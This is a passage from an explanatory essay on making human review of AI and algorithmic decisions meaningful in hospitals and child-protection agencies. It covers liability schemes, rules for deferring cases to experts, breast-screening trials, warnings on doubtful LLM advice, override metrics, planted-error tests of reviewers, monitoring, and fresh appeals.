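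3. **Can people oversee this particular tool?** The agency would test it first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it, and keep monitoring them after launch.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. Green suggests a city council vote, like the one Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires for surveillance technology, or the American procedure in which federal agencies publish a draft rule and answer public comments.

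Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping for child protection. He mentions that Allegheny's workers overrode many wrong scores, but treats this as an exception. The later Colorado trial found signs that teams with a score made better choices about which families to investigate. But the trial supports his proposal, because it closely resembles the test he wants agencies to run, and the tool did fairly well in it.

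Public approval is the weaker part of the plan. Under community pressure, Flint gave up an accurate tool for finding dangerous pipes, so a vote can reject a good tool. A council would also decide for families who are few, poor and often unwilling to speak in public about an investigation. Publishing the evidence seems worthwhile even where a vote isn't, because lawyers, journalists and researchers can then challenge it.

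### What if nobody has to sign?

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can ask the doctor what happened, complain to a licensing board and sue. If the law no longer required a doctor to approve the software's diagnosis, the hospital might blame the software, and its maker might blame the hospital for using it badly. The patient would have to find a fault in a model that even its developers can't fully explain. This is a serious reason to keep requiring a named professional's approval, even if that person catches few errors.

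Patients have less protection when the professional only signs. They have someone to sue, but no one who can explain the decision. The doctor may not know why the software suggested a dose, and may never have seen the patient's file.

Removing the signature doesn't have to leave a gap in liability. In Utah, Doctronic's malpractice insurance already covers its prescription AI. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively difficult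 to prove one.

A doctor's involvement can protect a product's maker from liability. American courts have often held that drug and device companies meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. A company would find that defence harder to use if no doctor were involved.

### Ways to share the liability

The law could put the cost of an error on any of the parties, and each choice changes a different person's behaviour.

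| Who pays first | What this encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician who signed | Careful attention to each patient | The clinician can't change the software or the schedule, and may agree with the AI for safety |
| The hospital, clinic or insurer | Choosing good tools, allowing enough time and tracking results | A small clinic can't test software itself |
| The developer | Fixing faults that affect every customer | The developer doesn't control how each clinic uses the tool |
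| A fund financed by fees on AI tools | Quick payment without a search for fault | Nobody has much reason to improve |

Suppose a hospital's software labels 10,000 scans normal. Having a radiologist recheck each one for two minutes would take about 333 hours and cost roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour. Suppose also that the recheck would find two cancers, and that missing them would lead to $400,000 in compensation for each. If the hospital has to pay the compensation, it would save money by allowing time for the recheck. If the radiologist's own insurance pays, the hospital saves $67,000 by not allowing it. The radiologist would want the extra time but has no power to schedule it.

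This is a strong argument for making the institution pay first, with a right to recover money from a developer whose product was faulty. Many hospitals already pay for their employees' negligence. But a court usually has to find that an employee was negligent first, so the clinician can still end up as the defendant whose conduct the trial examines. The law could instead hold the hospital directly responsible for giving reviewers an impossible workload. A developer with a strong bargaining position can also use its contracts to make customers accept the losses. A patient would be safer if the law allowed a claim for the full amount against any party at fault and left the companies to divide the bill.

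Reviewers should still bear some personal liability. A clinician who has ten minutes and a clear warning but doesn't open the file has made that choice without being forced by an employer. At the clinic with the "approve all" button, much of the fault is the doctor's if they could have spent an hour on the list. If the schedule didn't allow that, most of the fault is the clinic's, and the developer who added the button should bear part of the liability.

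Child protection is harder to fit into any of these schemes, because American law gives caseworkers and public agencies considerable immunity. It also treats wrongly removing a child differently from wrongly leaving one at home. Parents can sometimes sue over a wrongful removal, as the disabled couple in Allegheny County are trying to do. In 1989, the US Supreme Court rejected a constitutional claim on behalf of Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old whose father had beaten him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County workers had recorded signs of abuse for months but left him at home. The court held that the Constitution generally doesn't require the state to protect a child from a parent, so a family in that position has to rely on state law, which may not let them sue.

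## What makes a human check work?

Liability gives hospitals and agencies a reason to improve their reviews, but not a method. Asking reviewers to concentrate harder is easy but probably does little. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue against relying on clinicians' watchfulness alone and suggest designing the work to support them. Researchers have tested a few such designs, mostly in breast screening or on written cases. A hospital or agency would have to test the others itself, and Green says it should publish the results before launch.

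### Sending people the cases where they help

A reviewer who checks everything spends most of the day on cases that the software got right. Deferral avoids this by giving the person only the cases where their judgment is worth its cost. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, trace the rule to work that C. K. Chow published in 1970. In simple notation, the software should pass on a case when

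L(person) + c < L(AI)

Here L(AI) is the average harm expected if the software decides a case like this one, L(person) is the average harm expected if the person decides it, and c is the cost of the person's time.

Suppose missing a diseased heart valve causes $10,000 of harm and a needless heart scan costs $200. The software is about to label a heart normal. A doctor who listened again would catch two-thirds of the diseased hearts, send 5% of the healthy ones for a needless scan, and use $50 of time per heart.

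| Chance that the heart is diseased | Expected loss if the software decides | Expected loss if the doctor decides, with the $50 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $226 | Doctor |
| 0.2% | $20 | $67 | Software |

The two columns are equal when the chance of disease is about 0.9%. The software should therefore call the doctor even when it estimates a 98% chance that the heart is healthy. A manager who picked a round threshold, such as asking a doctor only when certainty is below 90%, would send home many patients whom the doctor should have examined.

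A rule for choosing which cases go to a person needs estimates of how well both the person and the software would do. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes training two models together, one to classify cases and another to decide whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Soen and colleagues point out that simpler rules based only on the software's certainty can fail when the cases change or the experts are specialised. For example, a children's heart specialist and a family doctor should not receive the same cases.

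More seriously, deferral fails when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because it doesn't send that case to a person. Deferral works only if the software's estimated probabilities match how often disease actually occurs, and somebody has to keep checking that they do.

### One radiologist or two

The best evidence for dividing the work comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, but the trial changed this for half of the women (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). Software gave each of their mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10.

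At least one person still read every woman's images, and the software determined only whether they got a second reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. They saw the risk score from the start but first looked at each image without the software's marks, which appeared only at scores of 8 and above. They were also instructed to call back the women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

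Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed all of the roughly 106,000 women to see whether making fewer readings had caused radiologists to miss cancers. The first row below comes from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

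| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would do more than 20% worse. The result rules that out fairly well, so screening with far fewer readings was at least about as safe.

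It is less clear how much better it was. About two-thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening, and the rest from the 0.2 fewer that appeared later. Some of the extra cancers were probably caught early enough to spare women worse treatment, but others may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

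The trial also changed several things at once, so the extra cancers found can't all be attributed to the division of work. The risk scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% may each have helped radiologists find more cancers. Lång and colleagues counted readings, not minutes, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

Results from ordinary screening programmes also support this. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a study of 463,094 women, German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They called women back at about the same rate with or without AI. The women were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed.

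*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a Spanish study in which software cleared low-risk mammograms with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The radiologists' workload fell by 64%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, so the programme called back seven more women for each extra cancer it found. The extra recalls may be acceptable where radiologists are scarce, but the Swedish design avoided them.

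A hospital with enough radiologists could instead keep both radiologists for each mammogram and add the software as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists never saw the AI's result. A high risk score sent the mammogram to a joint meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. This did better than conventional reading. Radiologists do as many readings as before and have more meetings, but they can't miss a cancer because they relied on the software.

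In Allegheny County, a worker needs a supervisor's agreement to close a very high-scoring report, a rule that resembles the Swedish second reading. The Spanish design would work badly there. A mammogram contains most of the evidence the radiologist would use, but the county's score doesn't include what the caller said. If software closed low-scoring reports by itself, nobody would weigh that information.

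### Warnings about doubtful advice

When a person reviews a case, the software can indicate how much to trust its answer. Qazi's team tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors who had training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could open advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases.

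Half of the doctors saw only the advice, and the others also saw two signals. A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below it, a traffic light rated the advice for each case. According to the trial's registration, three AI models from different companies each produced a confidence score for the advice. The light was red if the average score fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three scores were the maximum, and orange in between.

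Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true effect could be quite small. The increase is about half of the 14-point gap between doctors given sound advice and those given partly wrong advice in the team's first trial, but the trials used different models.

The method needs only a few extra model queries per case and takes none of the doctor's time, which makes it attractive even if the benefit is modest. It should help with the problem in the heart-sound experiment, where participants had only an out-of-date accuracy figure to guide them. But models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and rate it green. One of the three raters was also ChatGPT-5.1. That matters little when researchers have written the errors, but in a hospital the model would be helping to rate its own output. The single average score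 over all six cases also can't show whether the lights made doctors doubt good advice.

### Who should answer first?

Warnings help a doctor judge an answer that is already on the screen. Everett and colleagues went further and had the AI comment on where it and the doctor disagreed. The AI listed the possible diagnoses, who had suggested each, and the evidence for and against them.

Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they answered before or after seeing its response, and neither order was clearly better overall. In the 146 cases where the doctor answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 after the doctor saw the AI's response and fell in 12. Seeing the response helped about four times as often as it hurt, but one patient in twelve would have been worse off.

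The trial can't show what the commentary added, because both groups could use it. Doctors who answered first saw it automatically, except in the tenth of their cases where the AI left it out, while the others had to ask for it. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the 2023 trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 barely helped doctors on the same cases. That is plausible, but 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in this one.

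Letting the AI go first looks slightly better for the current patient and is quicker, and having the doctor judge first gave no protection in the heart-sound study. But a hospital has another reason to ask for the doctor's answer first, because it can't otherwise tell what the doctor would have done alone. It could require this in a random tenth of cases. At about a minute and a half each, a doctor with 60 cases would lose nine minutes instead of ninety. The software should also hide the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own, so the AI can't copy it.

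### Why an override rate proves little

Many organisations already count overrides because the software records them automatically, but the count is almost useless for judging the quality of the human check. Suppose software gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and three doctors each review all 1,000.

| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
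| Dr Ahmed | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Dr Brown | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Dr Clark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Dr Ahmed and Dr Brown both override the software in 10% of cases, which is also the software's error rate. Dr Ahmed removes more than half of the errors, while Dr Brown, who overrides at random, nearly doubles them. A manager who set a target override rate of 10% would be satisfied with both, and would push Dr Clark towards overriding at random too.

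*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. That is right over enough cases, but when errors are rare, it takes many cases to tell. If one "normal" label in 442 is wrong on average, a perfect doctor would find nothing to override in more than a third of batches of 442.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers refer cases upwards, near misses, and whether reviewers could actually have changed the outcome. To judge the quality of overrides, a hospital has to record the doctor's first opinion, the AI's output, the final decision and what turned out to be true. The last is the hardest to record, because if the doctor and the software both call a heart normal, nobody orders the scan that could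 show they were wrong. To find such errors, the hospital would have to scan a random sample of those patients, which costs money and inconveniences healthy people.

A child-protection agency can't order a scan to check its decisions, but it can match the reports it closed against later hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did in Colorado. This takes a year or more and misses harm that never leads to a hospital visit, but it covers the children nobody visited.

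### Testing the reviewer

Planted errors give a faster answer. They might also help reviewers stay vigilant. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that people become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes. Airport baggage screeners have long had the same problem because they almost never see a real weapon. Screening software therefore inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that the picture was planted.

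A hospital could test its human check by mixing old recordings with known diagnoses into the day's list and attaching a wrong label to some of them. This is safer than altering a current patient's result, which could do harm if the system failed to correct it. A child welfare agency could give a team a closed case with a false score, because a false low score on a live report might leave a child in danger.

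The hospital needs to test a doctor with a fair number of planted errors before judging their performance. If a doctor catches 10 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Twenty tests are enough to distinguish a doctor who catches nearly everything from one who catches almost nothing, but the hospital would need a whole department's results to tell whether a new screen layout helped. Regular tests may also keep doctors alert, but this is an inference, because the experiments described earlier used planted errors to measure reviewers, not to train them.

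Reviewers also need time to pass such a test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes allowing more time than a competent reviewer needs. If that isn't possible, the organisation should let the machine act within tight limits instead of queueing decisions for approval. For the clinic with 60 overnight suggestions, careful three-minute checks would take three hours. If the software could reliably pick out the 15 suggestions that most needed a doctor, checking them would take 45 minutes, but the clinic would have to admit that it had automated the other 45 decisions and meet the legal conditions for doing so.

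No trial has established the right minimum review time, and a timer that locks the "approve" button only guarantees that the doctor waits. The doctors in Pakistan accepted wrong answers even though they weren't rushed. Time records are much more useful for showing that a review can't have happened, as with Cigna's 1.2-second denials, than for showing that one did.

### Watching the tool and being able to stop it

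Even a reviewer who passes every test sees too few cases to notice that the software is getting worse. The stethoscope software in the earlier example raises about 116 alarms per 1,000 patients. If a fault halves that number, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day will get about one alarm a day instead of two, but the doctor also gets only one on many days when the software is working normally. A group of clinics that pools results from 1,000 patients will count about 58 alarms instead of 116, a drop too large to be chance.

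A computer can easily count alarms every night, but the count won't reveal a fault that moves alarms to the wrong patients without changing their number. The clinics therefore also need to compare a sample of labels with confirmed diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. The test showed, as routine use had not, that given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool would pick the one with sepsis about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

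Somebody has to act on the finding. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, tells the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the supplier. A committee can also restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The hospital should name one person responsible for acting. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the problem to the other.

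Deciding in advance which result triggers a suspension also helps. The child guidance centre in Mie failed to do this for its home visits. Staff must also be able to work without the tool. A department that has lost the skill or cut the posts needed to read its own scans can't in practice switch the software off, whatever its rules are.

Auditing these tools takes specialist work. According to Scientific American, Stanford needed eight to ten months and 115 hours of labour to audit two models for fairness and reliability. At that rate, a hospital with 50 tools would need about 2,900 hours, roughly a year and a half of one person's time, for a single round of audits. A small clinic can't do that, so it would have to share the work or depend on a regulator or supplier.

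### An appeal to fresh eyes

Monitoring finds faults that affect many people, but a mother whom the agency has confused with someone else needs an appeal. The appeal's value depends on whether the person hearing it considers the case afresh. In the Swedish trial, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, as is normal in that region, so the first verdict could influence the second. A person who begins an appeal by reading the score and the original reasons is open to the same influence.

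A better procedure would hide both until the new reviewer has read the file, heard the family or patient, and written down a view. The reviewer could then read the first decision and explain any difference. The review can't be completely blind, because the reviewer can guess from the appeal that the family or patient disliked the first decision. The reviewer also needs information that the first one lacked, such as the nurse's request in the case of the father's photographs.

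Each such appeal takes about as long as the original decision. Since a young child can't file one, an agency should also give a random sample of closed reports the same fresh review. None of the trials described here tested this kind of review, so the case for it in both hospitals and agencies rests on reasoning and on individual failures.

### A checklist

The last column gives the basis for each item. "Trial" means that researchers compared people who worked this way with people who did not.

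| Step | In a hospital | In a child-protection agency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend reviewers' time where it matters | Give high-risk scans a second reader | Require a supervisor's agreement to close high-scoring reports | Trial for mammograms; weaker comparisons for child protection |
| Keep facts the tool lacks in human hands | Let the doctor question and examine the patient | Show the score before the team discusses the call | Trial in Colorado for the agency; reasoning for the hospital |
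| Flag doubtful advice case by case | Show a rating from several independent models | Mark scores based on missing or conflicting records | Trial on written cases for the hospital; reasoning for the agency |
| Have the AI comment on disagreements | Show the evidence for each diagnosis | Show which records raised the score | Trial of a whole system for the hospital; reasoning for the agency |
| Record some judgments made before seeing the AI's answer | Ask for this in a random tenth of cases | Do the same with closed cases | Reasoning; trials found no clear gain in accuracy |
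| Set a minimum time | Time careful reviewers, then limit the list | Limit the number of reports per meeting | Reasoning |
| Plant errors | Use old recordings with wrong labels | Use closed cases with false scores | Reasoning; experiments show only that this measures reviewers |
| Track what overrides lead to | Compare them with later diagnoses | Compare closed reports with hospital records | Reasoning |
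| Watch for faults and name someone who can suspend the tool | Count alarms nightly and verify a sample | Check scores against the source records after every update | Reasoning, supported by the heart-sound experiment and Allegheny's fault |
| Offer a fresh review | Hide the first result from the new doctor | Do the same, and sample closed reports | Reasoning |
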